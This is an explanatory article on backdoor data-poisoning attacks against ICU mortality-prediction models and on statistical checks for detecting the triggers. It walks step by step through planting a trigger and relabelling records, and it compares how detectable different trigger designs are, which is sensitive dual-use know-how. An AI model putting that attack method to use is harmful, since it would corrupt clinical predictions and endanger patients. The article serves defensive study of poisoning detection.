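# How simple statistics detect backdoor triggers in patient records

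## Backdoor triggers, patient records and simple statistical checks

A backdoor attack corrupts a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to a small share of the training records and usually changes their labels. The trained model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when a new input contains the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first such attack, against image classifiers, to 2017. Researchers have since built versions for speech, text, malware detection and hospital records.

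A trigger is harder to hide in hospital records than in a photograph, where a few odd pixels can go unnoticed, because a table of vital signs has a good deal of structure. A patient's height stays the same from hour to hour, the two blood-pressure readings tend to rise and fall together, and nurses take some measurements hourly and others once. A trigger that doesn't fit this structure may be detectable with simple statistics. Whoever trains or runs a hospital model has to decide which statistics to compute and how far to trust a clean result.

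### One attack from start to finish

An attacker might target a model that uses records from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The attacker wants to make the model predict death on demand.

The attacker first creates the trigger, a table with a small number for each vital sign at each hour, such as +3 for heart rate at hour 10 and −0.1 for temperature at hour 11. The attacker then picks a record from the training set, say that of a man who survived, and adds the trigger to his readings, so a heart rate of 84 at hour 10 becomes 87. The attacker also changes his outcome from "survived" to "died", which is the target label, the answer the attacker later wants from the model. The attacker alters other survivors' records in the same way, using the same table. If the attacker alters 1% of the training records, the poisoning rate is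 1%.

The hospital trains its model on these records. A model tends to learn patterns that predict the label, and every record with the trigger is labelled "died", so this one learns the trigger along with the real signs of decline. Months later, a woman with a good outlook arrives in intensive care. The attacker adds the same numbers to her readings before they reach the model, which then predicts that she is likely to die. Without those numbers, it would have rated her as low-risk.

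Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, ran this sequence against a logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, using randomly drawn triggers and poisoning rates from 1% to 5%. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test records that the model assigns to the target label. They rightly counted only test patients whose true label differed from the target, since a patient whose death the model would have predicted anyway doesn't show whether the trigger worked. They also ran the attack in the other direction, with "survived" as the target label. This version is arguably more dangerous, because it makes a deteriorating patient look safe to a hospital that sets its priorities by predicted risk.

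A backdoor attacker needs access to both the training data and the new patient's record. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists hospital staff whose ordinary jobs would let them insert poisoned records: radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators. The paper's attack scenarios are projections, and it documents no real incident. An outside firm that trains the model for the hospital could also plant a backdoor.

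In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels alone and adds the trigger only to records that already have the target label, so a reviewer who compares outcomes with the hospital's own files finds nothing wrong. According to NIST, this kind of attack typically requires poisoning more records than one that changes labels.

### Why good accuracy proves nothing

Data poisoning is older than backdoors, and much of it has the cruder aim of making the model perform badly overall. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that standard performance measures usually reveal it because they fall sharply. A backdoor attacker wants those measures to stay high so that the hospital uses the model.

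Even when run carefully, the standard test cannot detect a backdoor. The developer sets aside some clean records, runs the model on them and counts the correct answers. None of those records contains the trigger, so the count doesn't measure what the model does when the trigger is present.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 corrupted pictures, 5% of one class, to a standard collection of small photographs. Models trained on this collection still scored 92–93% on clean test images, the same as a model trained on clean data, but they put close to 90% of the triggered images in the attacker's class. For models of program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that existing attacks could lead developers to prefer the poisoned model to the clean one.

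Backdoor attacks on patient records also barely lower a model's score on clean data, with one exception. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) scored their mortality models by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure between 0 and 1 that suits data in which deaths are rare. Their attack lowered the score on clean records by about 0.01 on average, but the drop was noticeable when they made "survived" the target label and poisoned 5% of the training set. Deaths made up only 13.5% of that set, so the attack had used more than a third of them, leaving too few for the models to learn from. A steady score therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor, though a fall can reveal an attack that poisons too many records.

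### The intensive-care benchmark

Much of the evidence on patient records comes from MIMIC-III, a public database that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) describe in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. It covers admissions to the critical-care units of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, from 2001 to 2012, as *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* notes. A threshold that works on these records may need resetting for other records.

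Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, turned the database into a set of standard prediction tasks, including predicting death in hospital. They excluded patients under 18, admissions with more than one intensive-care stay or a transfer between units, and stays shorter than 48 hours. That left 21,139 stays, with 17,903 for training and 3,236 for testing. Across both sets, 2,797 stays (13.23%) ended in death. These figures count stays, not patients, though later papers sometimes blur the distinction.

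Each stay is a table with 48 rows, one per hour, and 17 columns, one per variable, which makes 816 cells. Twelve variables are continuous:

- systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure
- heart rate, respiratory rate and temperature
- oxygen saturation and the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air
- glucose and blood pH
- height and weight

The other five are ordered categories: capillary refill (how quickly colour returns to pressed skin) and four scores from the Glasgow coma scale. Joe and colleagues report that about 57% of the cells are empty, so an average record has about 350 real measurements. The gaps are far from random. For example, a nurse may weigh a patient only once during the whole stay.

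Most models cannot accept empty cells, so the benchmark fills them. In the 2017 preprint of their paper, Harutyunyan and colleagues keep the last reading of a variable if an hour contains several. If it contains none, they carry the previous reading forward, or if there isn't one, insert a "normal" value, such as 86 for heart rate, 59 for diastolic pressure or 170 cm for height. They then rescale each numeric variable by its mean and standard deviation. They also give the model a missingness mask, a second table of ones and zeros that distinguishes measured values from filled-in ones.

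If an attacker alters a single weight reading at hour 3, the filling step copies the altered number into every later hour until the next weighing. The filling step also makes clean records look smoother over time than the measurements really were, so a defender gets different statistics depending on whether they compute them before or after it.

Attackers can also target the free text in the same database. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors in models that predict death from clinical notes. The statistics below apply to the table.

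### Variance, covariance and distance

Suppose that in clean records, systolic blood pressure has a mean, or average, of 118 and diastolic has a mean of 59 (all numbers here are illustrative). The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean, say 400 for systolic and 100 for diastolic. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so 20 and 10. The covariance is the average product of the two variables' deviations, and it is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. If the covariance is 160, dividing it by both standard deviations gives a correlation of 160/(20 × 10) = 0.8.

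Suppose one patient has a blood pressure of 138 over 69, which is one standard deviation above the mean on both readings. A second patient has 138 over 49, which is one standard deviation above the mean on systolic pressure and one below on diastolic. Each reading is equally far from its mean, so a limit on either reading alone would flag neither patient. But the second patient's combination is much more unusual, because clean patients often have both pressures high and seldom have one high and the other low.

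Mahalanobis distance puts a number on this. It measures a deviation against how much clean data varies in that direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T C^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here x is the record, μ is the vector of means and C is the covariance matrix, the table of all variances and covariances. With two variables the formula reduces to d² = (a² − 2rab + b²)/(1 − r²), where a and b are the deviations in standard deviations and r is the correlation. For the first patient, d² = (1 − 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 1.11, so d is about 1.05. For the second, d² = (1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 10, so d is about 3.16. If clean pressures follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 57% of clean patients have a larger d than the first patient and 0.7% have a larger d than the second.

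Whitening gives the same distances. It rescales the data so that clean records vary equally in every direction and no correlations remain. In the example, the direction "both up together" has a variance of 1.8 in standardised units and the direction "one up, one down" has a variance of 0.2. Dividing the values along each direction by their standard deviation shrinks the first direction and stretches the second. Straight-line distance from the centre then equals Mahalanobis distance, which is 1.05 for the first patient and 3.16 for the second.

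Autocorrelation, the correlation of a variable with itself at an earlier time, can expose careless triggers. Suppose the two variables are systolic pressure at hour 10 and at hour 11, again with a correlation of 0.8. A trigger that pushes the first up by one standard deviation and the second down by one has a size of 3.16, as before. For height, with a correlation of 0.99 between successive hours, the same push has a size of about 14. Joe and colleagues use height as their example of a variable that a white-noise trigger, whose entries are independent draws, would visibly disturb.

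They also use Mahalanobis distance to measure the trigger by itself, but a defender sees the trigger only after it has been added to a patient's record. Because patients already differ from one another, a trigger of a given size can move an ordinary record further from the average or an unusual one closer to it.

### Five simple checks

A range check flags any value outside fixed limits, such as a negative height or a blood pH of 9. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues note in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) that triggers made of values outside a variable's normal range are easy to spot as outliers. An attacker can respond with an in-bounds trigger, which uses only values that occur in the clean data.

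A Mahalanobis distance test computes d for each record and flags those whose distance exceeds a limit. It can catch unusual combinations of ordinary values, but it needs a reliable estimate of the covariance matrix, which is 816 by 816 when the test uses all 816 cells.

Isolation Forest is an off-the-shelf outlier detector. It repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen variables and flags the records that are isolated after only a few splits.

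DBSCAN is a clustering method that groups records with enough neighbours within a set radius and marks the rest as noise. A defender can then inspect both the noise and any small, separate cluster.

Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, uses a model's internal features instead of the raw table. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and collects the features it computes for all the records with one label. The defender then finds the direction in which those features vary most, scores each record by its distance from the average along that direction, deletes the highest-scoring records and trains again. The method needs labels, a trained model and a guess at the maximum number of poisoned records.

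### Thresholds and false alarms

Someone must choose a setting for each of the five checks. For a check that scores each record, the setting is a threshold, and the defender treats any record that scores above it as suspect. Lowering the threshold catches more triggers but also flags more clean records. The share of clean records flagged is the false-positive rate. In the blood-pressure example, a threshold of 3.16 gives a false-positive rate of 0.7% if the data follow the bell curve. Intensive-care data often do not, because they have long tails and default values in place of missing readings, so it is safer to set the threshold by counting how many records it flags among those the defender has good reason to believe are clean.

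Even a low false-positive rate can create a lot of review work. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of the benchmark's 17,903 training stays, or 179 records. A check with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 886 clean stays. Even if it caught all 179 poisoned records, more than four in five flags would be false. At a rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 18 clean stays, and a person could review the whole list in an afternoon or two.

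Running many checks at once raises the false-positive rate. If a defender applies a separate limit to each of the 17 variables and each limit wrongly flags 1% of clean records, together they flag nearly 16%, assuming the errors are independent. A detection rate is nearly meaningless without a false-positive rate, since a check that flags every record detects every trigger.

### Training time and test time

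A defender at training time has thousands of records, knows the outcome of each stay, and can spend days checking them. The defender can compare records with one another, compare patients who died with those who survived, and train a trial model to examine. But the data used to estimate the means and covariances may already contain poisoned records, which would distort those estimates.

At test time, the defender has one patient's record, does not yet know the outcome, and must check the record quickly. The defender can only compare it with reference figures from earlier, clean data. A hospital that buys a finished model may always face these limits because it never sees the training set. Pleiter and colleagues note that Spectral Signatures is hardly usable when an untrusted outsider trained the model and will not hand over the poisoned records.

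A single-record test checks one record at a time, so it works in both settings. Range checks, Mahalanobis tests and Isolation Forest are single-record tests, though the defender must first fit Isolation Forest to reference data. A group test, such as DBSCAN or Spectral Signatures, searches a whole dataset for a subgroup that shares some unusual feature, and it belongs at training time.

Single-record and group tests can give different results for the same trigger. An extra 5 mmHg of systolic pressure at hour 20 is a quarter of a standard deviation in the example above, and no sensible single-record test would flag it. But if 179 records all have the same small additions in the same cells and the label "died", they form a pattern that a group test could detect. The attacker can shrink this group by poisoning fewer records, though that usually makes the attack less successful. NIST describes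 this as a trade-off, in which cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it and less well against stealthy attacks.

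## A visual comparison of three triggers in intensive-care records

In their 2021 paper, Joe and colleagues compare three ways of drawing a trigger for patient records. They conclude that two of them, white noise and a draw from the covariance of the whole record, "can be detected easily by a simple defense method". The third, which they use for their own attack, follows each variable's typical course over time. Their evidence is a figure that lets readers compare the triggers by eye, and they did not run a detector on any of the three. The claim is probably right about white noise, at least for some variables. It is much less certain for the whole-record covariance, where it depends on an estimation step that they don't describe.

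### How each trigger is drawn

All three triggers are tables of random numbers, one for each cell of the record. They differ in which numbers move together.

For a white-noise trigger, the attacker draws each of the table's 816 numbers independently. For a full-covariance trigger, the attacker treats the table as one list of 816 numbers, estimates a single 816 by 816 covariance matrix from patient records, and draws the whole table from a normal distribution with that covariance. A rise in heart rate at hour 10 can then accompany a rise in respiratory rate at hour 12, if patient records tend to show that pattern.

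The temporal-covariance trigger is a compromise. The attacker estimates 17 separate matrices, one per variable, each 48 by 48. Systolic pressure at hour 10 is linked to systolic pressure at hour 11, but not to diastolic pressure at any hour. (A workshop poster by Joe and colleagues labels these matrices 17 by 17, apparently by mistake, since its worked example draws one number per hour.) The attacker then rescales each column and adds it to the record:

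$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + s\,\frac{t_i}{d(t_i)}, \qquad t_i \sim N(0, C_i)$$

Here x_i is the patient's 48 values for variable i, C_i is that variable's covariance over time, t_i is the random draw, and d(t_i) is the draw's Mahalanobis distance under C_i. Dividing the draw by d(t_i) and multiplying by s gives every column a distance of exactly s. Joe and colleagues call s the strength and never set it above 2.

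A strength of 2 is modest. An unscaled draw of 48 numbers has a distance of about √48, or 6.9, so rescaling it to 2 shrinks it to less than a third of its original size. The typical change in any one hour is then 2/√48, or 0.29, standard deviations. With the illustrative standard deviation of 20 mmHg for systolic pressure, that is about 6 mmHg.

Two further rules keep the altered record plausible. The first is that a variable with ordered categories can take only the values of those categories. The poster gives the example of a table that codes women as 0 and men as 1, where carelessly added noise produces a patient whose sex is 1.5. In the benchmark, the rule matters for capillary refill and the coma scores. *Exploratory Analysis of Federated Learning Methods with Differential Privacy on MIMIC-III* (Horvath, Berchier and colleagues, 2023) lists 2 categories for capillary refill, 13 for the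 total coma score and between 8 and 12 for each of its three parts. A value between two categories would reveal the trigger to anyone who listed the distinct values in the column.

The second rule is that the attacker changes only measured cells. Since about 57% of cells are missing, the average poisoned record contains fewer than half of the trigger's values, and which ones it contains varies from patient to patient.

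### What white noise gets wrong

Height shows the problem most clearly. Hourly heights of 170, 173, 168 and 171 cm are wrong for an adult, even though each number is ordinary. A temporal-covariance trigger avoids this. Heights in clean records are almost perfectly correlated across hours, so a draw from their covariance is close to a single number repeated 48 times, and the patient's recorded height stays nearly constant at a value such as 173 cm.

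Small changes are harder to notice in blood pressure than in height, because blood pressure rises and falls over a stay and a few mmHg of extra jitter can look like ordinary variation. Joe and colleagues use this contrast to explain their method, which allows little change over time in height and more in blood pressure.

A short calculation shows how large the difference is. It assumes that the correlation between successive hours is 0.8 for blood pressure and 0.99 for height, and that it fades steadily as the hours get further apart. It also assumes that a white-noise trigger has the same typical hourly change, 0.29 standard deviations, as a temporal-covariance trigger of strength 2.

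| | Blood pressure | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the temporal-covariance trigger | 2 | 2 |
| Distance of white noise with the same hourly change | 4.2 | 20 |
| Hourly change of white noise shrunk to a distance of 2 | 0.14 SD | 0.03 SD |

For height, the white-noise trigger is about ten times as unusual as the smoother one, although both change each hour's value by about the same amount. A defender could notice this without a covariance matrix. Harutyunyan and colleagues already compute the standard deviation of each variable within a stay, among the 714 summary features for their logistic regression. A very simple defence would flag any stay in which height varies. It would also flag clean stays in which two nurses recorded different heights, so someone would need to count these false alarms.

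The missing-cell rule weakens the height example, though. If a nurse recorded a patient's height once, the attacker can alter only that number. The benchmark's filling step then carries it forward, so the model receives a flat line whichever trigger the attacker used. White noise leaves a zigzag only if the record has at least two measurements. For many patients, a defender would therefore do better to look at variables recorded hourly, which contain more of the trigger, although their clean values also vary more.

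### How well the attack worked

Joe and colleagues presented the work at a workshop on trustworthy AI for healthcare in February 2021 and posted the paper that June. Besides the logistic regression, they attacked two neural networks, a multilayer perceptron (a basic design) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the record hour by hour. They altered roughly 180 to 900 training stays (1% to 5%), varied the strength from 0.5 to 2, and ran each setting five times.

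At trigger strength 2, the attack success rate was between 97% and 100%. The models' performance on clean records hardly changed. Success rose with both trigger strength and poisoning rate, so an attacker who uses a fainter trigger or poisons fewer records will fail more often.

These results show that the temporal-covariance trigger works as an attack on three fairly small models, but not that it is harder to find than the other two triggers. An attack can have a high success rate even if a hospital's data checks would catch the pattern the model learned. The paper relies on the figure as evidence of stealth.

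### A judgement made by eye

A claim that a simple method detects a trigger would normally be supported by the name of the method, its threshold, the share of triggers it caught and the share of clean records it wrongly flagged. Joe and colleagues give none of these. A reader can agree from pictures of the three triggers that one looks more natural than the others, but a defender sees only the altered record. In that record, a distance of 2 is small compared with the roughly 6.9 found in a typical clean patient's 48 readings of one variable.

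The paper's text also doesn't explain how the three triggers were matched in size, which heavily affects the comparison. The last two rows of the table above describe the same kind of white noise. When it is matched to the smoother trigger by hourly change, it has a distance of 20 on height and looks absurd. When it is matched by Mahalanobis distance, it changes height by about 3 millimetres an hour (if heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm), and few people would spot it on a plot. A Mahalanobis test on the height column would then be no more likely to flag it than to flag the smoother trigger.

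Size is even harder to match for the full-covariance trigger, because its distance covers the whole record at once. A strength of 2 for each of 17 variables adds up to √(17 × 4), or about 8.2, if the variables are unrelated. With a total distance of 2, the full-covariance trigger would make hourly changes about a quarter as large as those of the temporal-covariance trigger, so it would look fainter. With a total distance of 8.2, its changes would be about the same size, and the two triggers would look about equally strong.

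The poster by Joe and colleagues shows that the concern is real. It plots a "naive" trigger, drawn with a standard deviation of 1, beside their own trigger multiplied by ten. The scaling is a reasonable way to show the difference in shape, since their smooth curve might otherwise be too flat to see, but it makes the plot unsuitable for judging which trigger a detector would find first.

### Is the full covariance badly estimated?

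White noise looks wrong because it ignores the structure of the records. The full-covariance trigger looks no better than the temporal-covariance trigger, even though it is supposed to respect all of that structure. Joe and colleagues attribute this to the full matrix being too large to estimate well.

The 17 smaller matrices have the advantage of fewer free parameters. A symmetric 816 by 816 matrix has 816 × 817/2 = 333,336, while the smaller ones have 17 × (48 × 49/2) = 19,992 in total. The benchmark has 17,903 training stays, so the full matrix has nearly 19 parameters per stay and the smaller ones together have about one.

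The task is easier than that count suggests, because a complete record supplies 816 numbers and every record helps to estimate every entry of the matrix. *The Masked Sample Covariance Estimator* (2011) summarises the standard result that the estimate is typically precise once the number of records is proportional to the number of variables, if extreme values are rare enough. The estimate fails outright when there are fewer records than variables. Here there are about 22 stays for each of the 816 cells, which is adequate but not ample. Each small matrix has 373 stays for each of its 48 cells.

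Missing cells change the picture. Jurczak and Rohde (2015), in *Spectral Analysis of High-Dimensional Sample Covariance Matrices with Missing Observations*, work out what happens when one estimates each covariance from the records in which both cells were measured. They take the simplest case, in which the cells are uncorrelated, all have a true variance of 1, and go missing at random with equal probability. In a large table, the smallest and largest variances that the estimated matrix assigns to any direction approach

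$$\lambda_{\min} = \frac{(1-\sqrt{y})^2-(1-p)}{p}, \qquad \lambda_{\max} = \frac{(1+\sqrt{y})^2-(1-p)}{p}$$

where y is the number of cells divided by the number of records and p is the share of cells that were measured. A perfect estimate would give 1 for both. The table below applies the formulas to the benchmark's training set.

| | Full matrix (816 cells) | One variable (48 cells) |
|---|---|---|
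| Estimated variances, complete records | 0.62 to 1.47 | 0.90 to 1.11 |
| Estimated variances, 43% of cells measured | 0.11 to 2.10 | 0.77 to 1.25 |
| Share measured below which the matrix breaks down | 38% | 10% |

The full matrix is somewhat inaccurate with complete records. When only 43% of cells are measured, its estimated variance in the worst direction is about nine times too small. With slightly fewer cells measured, the matrix would have a negative variance in some direction, which is impossible for real data, and it would need repair before anyone could draw a trigger from it. The single-variable matrices are much less likely to break down this way.

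Lounici (2012), in *High-dimensional covariance matrix estimation with missing observations*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. If only a share δ of the cells is measured, estimating a covariance to the same precision takes about 1/δ² times as many records, because a record helps only when both cells are measured. With 43% of cells measured, the factor is 5.4, so the 17,903 incomplete stays give about the same precision as 3,300 complete ones.

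Real records depart from these assumptions in ways that mostly make matters worse, including for the temporal-covariance trigger. For example, if height at two successive hours has a correlation of 0.99, the true variance in the direction "one up, one down" is 0.01 in standardised units. If nurses measured height at each hour in 43% of stays, the attacker has to estimate that variance by subtracting a covariance, based on the 3,300 stays with both measurements, from variances based on about 7,700 stays each. The typical error is about 0.016, which is larger than the true variance, and the estimate is negative roughly one time in four. This happens inside the 48 by 48 matrix for height. If nurses measure height only once per stay, the two hours almost never both have a value, and the problem is much worse.

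So an attacker who estimates covariances from measured cells alone would have trouble with the full matrix and at least some trouble with the small ones. If the attacker fills the gaps first, the matrix can't produce negative variances, and the first row of the table above is the better guide. But filling distorts covariances. Lounici shows that putting a constant in every gap (zero, for data centred on zero) multiplies each variance by δ and each covariance between two cells by δ². With δ at 43%, a true correlation of 0.8 would shrink to 0.34. The benchmark's method of carrying the last value forward instead raises correlations within a variable, because it smooths the record over time. Joe and colleagues don't report how they handled missing cells in their estimate.

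The explanation has another gap, because sampling error in the matrix wouldn't by itself make a trigger easy to see. Suppose the attacker draws a trigger from an imperfect full matrix and rescales it to a distance of 2, as measured by that same matrix. Its true distance will differ somewhat from 2, because the matrix overstates the variance in some directions and understates it in others. With complete records, the true distance can't exceed 2 × √1.47, or 2.4. In Jurczak and Rohde's random-gaps case, it can't exceed 2.9. Most draws would land much closer to 2, since the errors largely cancel over 816 cells.

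Only the combination of missing cells and strong correlations does that. If the attacker estimates the "one up, one down" variance of height at 0.026 instead of 0.01, the trigger jumps about 1.6 times as far as it should between those two hours, and the same error across many pairs of hours would produce a visible zigzag. Joe and colleagues may have seen this, a size mismatch, or the effect of whatever repair their software applied to an invalid matrix. Their explanation is plausible if they used only measured cells, but rather weak if they used the filled table.

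A badly estimated covariance matrix can hurt a defender more than an attacker, because the attacker multiplies by the estimated variances while a Mahalanobis test divides by them. If the estimated variance in one direction is 0.11 but the true variance is 1, every clean patient appears three times as unusual in that direction as they are.

### What the preferred trigger leaves out

Of the 333,336 parameters in the full matrix, 313,344 describe links between different variables. The temporal-covariance trigger treats all of them as zero.

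The attacker draws the systolic and diastolic blood pressure triggers separately, so in any given hour there is an even chance that one goes up while the other goes down. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, shifting each by 0.29 standard deviations gives a distance of 0.3 if both move the same way and 0.9 if they move in opposite directions. Both distances are small for a single patient, but the attacker adds the same numbers to every poisoned record, so the mismatch recurs at the same hours in hundreds of stays. Separate draws will also break the nearly arithmetical links between some columns, such as the one between mean blood pressure and the systolic and diastolic readings.

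A well-estimated full covariance matrix would avoid much of this. In principle it describes clean records better than the 17 small matrices do, and an attacker who had it could draw a trigger that was smooth over time and consistent across variables. The paper's result is therefore about one particular estimate of the full covariance, and does not show that matching more of the data's structure makes a trigger easier to find.

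An attacker has other options besides estimating 19,992 or 333,336 parameters. One is to assume that every variable shares the same pattern over time and that the links between variables are the same at every hour. That takes one 48 by 48 matrix and one 17 by 17 matrix, or 1,328 free parameters once the overall scale is fixed. The assumption is crude, since height and heart rate plainly don't share a pattern, but it would keep the two pressures moving together. Another option is Lounici's estimator, which works directly from incomplete records. It needs fewer records when the variation is concentrated in a few directions, as it tends to be when many cells move together. The method was nine years old when Joe and colleagues published their paper, so a defender should assume that a competent attacker can do better than the full-covariance trigger in their figure.

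### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

Apparently not. No published study seems to have taken the three triggers, matched them in size and run a detector on them.

In the closest follow-up, from 2022, Joe and colleagues in the same group compared their 2021 trigger with a new one made from the pattern of missing values, but only on attack success. To reach a 98% success rate against logistic regression, the older trigger needed a poisoning rate of 3% and the newer one 0.4%. They attribute the difference to the older trigger's inconsistency. The missing-cell rule would explain at least part of that inconsistency, because the model sees a different part of the trigger in each record. They also describe attacks that change values directly as relatively easy to detect. Those attacks include their own 2021 temporal-covariance trigger, which was supposed to escape notice, but again they report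 no detector test of it.

Other researchers have used different data or studied different tasks. *BadCLM* (2024) attacks mortality prediction on MIMIC-III by placing a trigger in the text of clinical notes, so it has no hourly readings to compare. *TimeGuard* (2026), a defence for models that forecast time series, reviews earlier backdoor attacks on time series. Those on classifiers include attacks on physiological and activity signals, while the more recent attacks on forecasters optimise their triggers instead of drawing them from a covariance. *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) also defends forecasters, which predict the next values of a series. A defence built for that task doesn't show which triggers stand out in a table of readings with a single label.

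*TimeGuard* criticises one forecasting attack for assuming control over all the input variables, which in practice usually come from several separate sources. The same objection applies to the 2021 attack. In an intensive-care unit, heart rate comes from a monitor, glucose and pH often come from a laboratory, and a nurse enters the coma scores. Joe and colleagues assume that the attacker can edit the assembled record and so alter all 17 columns. If the attacker controls only one device, they can alter only its readings. The relationship between those readings and the untouched columns is then one of the more promising things to check.

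## Calculations for a single record

Nobody seems to have run a detector on these triggers, so the figures below are calculations of how well a Mahalanobis distance test would detect them. They assume that no cells are missing, that readings follow a normal distribution, and that the defender knows the exact mean and covariance of clean data. Real records depart from all three assumptions, which usually helps the attacker.

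As with the pictures, whether one trigger is easier to detect than another depends on how their sizes are matched. If a white-noise trigger and a temporal-covariance trigger change each reading by the same typical amount, the test can catch nearly all of the white noise and almost none of the smoother temporal-covariance trigger. If both have a Mahalanobis distance of 2, the test catches them at the same very low rate.

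### The test on one variable

Heart rate makes a convenient example. *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care* (Poette, Mouysset and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,167 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Heart rate had a mean of 86.6 beats a minute and a standard deviation of 18.4. Suppose that readings one hour apart have a correlation of 0.95, readings two hours apart 0.95², readings three hours apart 0.95³, and so on.

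A patient with a heart rate of 105 is then one standard deviation above the mean, and the best prediction for the next hour is 0.95 standard deviations above it, or 104. The actual reading typically misses such a prediction by √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31, standard deviations, which is 5.7 beats. Whitening the series means replacing each reading with its miss, measured against that typical size:

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_h = \frac{x_h - 0.95\,x_{h-1}}{\sqrt{1-0.95^2}} \quad (h = 2,\dots,48)$$

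Here x_h is the reading at hour h, in standard deviations from the mean. If the patient's next reading is 95 instead of 104, z is about −1.6.

In clean records, the 48 values of z are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squares, so by definition it follows a chi-squared distribution with 48 degrees of freedom. *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives the same result for any number of normally distributed variables. The squared distance averages 48, with a standard deviation of about 9.8, and exceeds 73.7 in 1% of clean records. A defender who accepts a 1% false-positive rate therefore flags any record whose squared distance is above 73.7 (a distance above 8.6).

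A trigger adds a fixed number m_h to each z_h. The squared distance becomes

$$\sum_h (z_h+m_h)^2 = \sum_h z_h^2 + 2\sum_h z_h m_h + d^2, \qquad d^2 = \sum_h m_h^2$$

where d is the trigger's own Mahalanobis distance. The middle term averages zero, because a patient's own misses are as likely to cancel the trigger as to reinforce it. On average, then, the trigger raises the squared distance by d². The new distribution is a noncentral chi-squared, with d² as its noncentrality. *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction* (2025) derives the same formula for anomalies that shift the mean of normally distributed data. The distribution depends on the trigger only through d. Two triggers with the same distance give the same detection rate, even if one is a slow drift and the other a zigzag.

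### Two triggers with the same hourly change

A temporal-covariance trigger of strength 2 adds 4 to the average squared distance, raising it from 48 to 52. This shift is small, since the squared distances of clean patients already vary by about 10 and the threshold is 73.7. The test catches 3% of the altered records. About 16% of all altered records end up closer to the average patient than before the attack.

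In the benchmark's training set, with 1% of stays poisoned, the test would flag about 182 stays, 5 of which carry the trigger, and miss the other 174 altered stays. A looser threshold hardly helps, since flagging 10% of clean records catches only 19% of the altered ones. At strength 0.5, the weakest setting Joe and colleagues tried, the test catches 1.1%, barely better than picking records at random.

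The typical hourly change in this trigger is 0.29 standard deviations, or 5.3 beats. To find the distance of white noise with the same hourly change, one can put it through the whitening formula. If its entries have variance σ², then from hour 2 onwards each m_h has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+0.95^2}{1-0.95^2} = 19.5\,\sigma^2$$

The first hour contributes only σ², which lowers the average to 19.1σ². A white-noise trigger therefore has a squared distance of 76.5, about 19 times the squared distance of 4 for a temporal-covariance trigger with the same hourly change. Its distance is 8.7, and the test catches 99.8% of records with a white-noise trigger at that distance. The distance varies between draws of the noise, and the detection rate averaged over many draws is about 98%.

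| Heart rate, correlation 0.95 | Temporal-covariance trigger | White noise, same hourly change | White noise, same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly change | 5.3 beats | 5.3 beats | 1.2 beats |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 8.7 | 2 |
| Share the test catches | 3% | 98–99.8% | 3% |

### Jumps from one hour to the next

White noise is easier to detect than a temporal-covariance trigger because clean readings change slowly. With a correlation of 0.95, a patient's heart rate typically moves by 5.8 beats from one hour to the next, although patients differ from one another by 18. A temporal-covariance trigger combines large slow movements and small jumps in the same proportions as the clean series, so it raises the typical jump to only 6.1 beats. White noise can go up by five beats in one hour and down by five in the next, which raises the typical jump to 9.5 beats. Because a record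 contains 47 jumps, this increase is hard to mistake for chance.

The correlation strongly affects how clearly white noise stands out. The next table keeps the noise's hourly change at 0.29 standard deviations and uses a typical draw.

| Correlation between neighbouring hours | Distance of the white noise | Share the test catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 77% |
| 0.95 | 8.7 | 99.8% |
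| 0.99 | 20 | practically 100% |

The temporal-covariance trigger stays at 3% in every row, because the attacker adapts it to whatever correlation the data have.

Assuming a correlation of 0.95 may overstate how much a defender can detect. Poette and colleagues report correlations between 0.8 and 0.9 for heart rate over lags of up to three hours, and heart rate was the steadiest of the four vital signs they studied, ahead of respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and mean blood pressure. So a defender would probably catch most of the white noise in heart rate, but could easily miss more than half of it in respiratory rate.

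### Two triggers with the same distance

An attacker can make white noise harder to detect by using less of it. Scaling it down to a distance of 2 reduces the typical change to 0.07 standard deviations, or 1.2 beats. The test then catches 3% of the altered records, the same share as for the temporal-covariance trigger, although the white noise is less than a quarter as large in beats.

A defender could test only the fastest half of the fluctuations, where white noise has a larger share of its distance than the temporal-covariance trigger does. This test catches about 4% of the white noise and 2% of the temporal-covariance trigger, too few to call either easy to detect.

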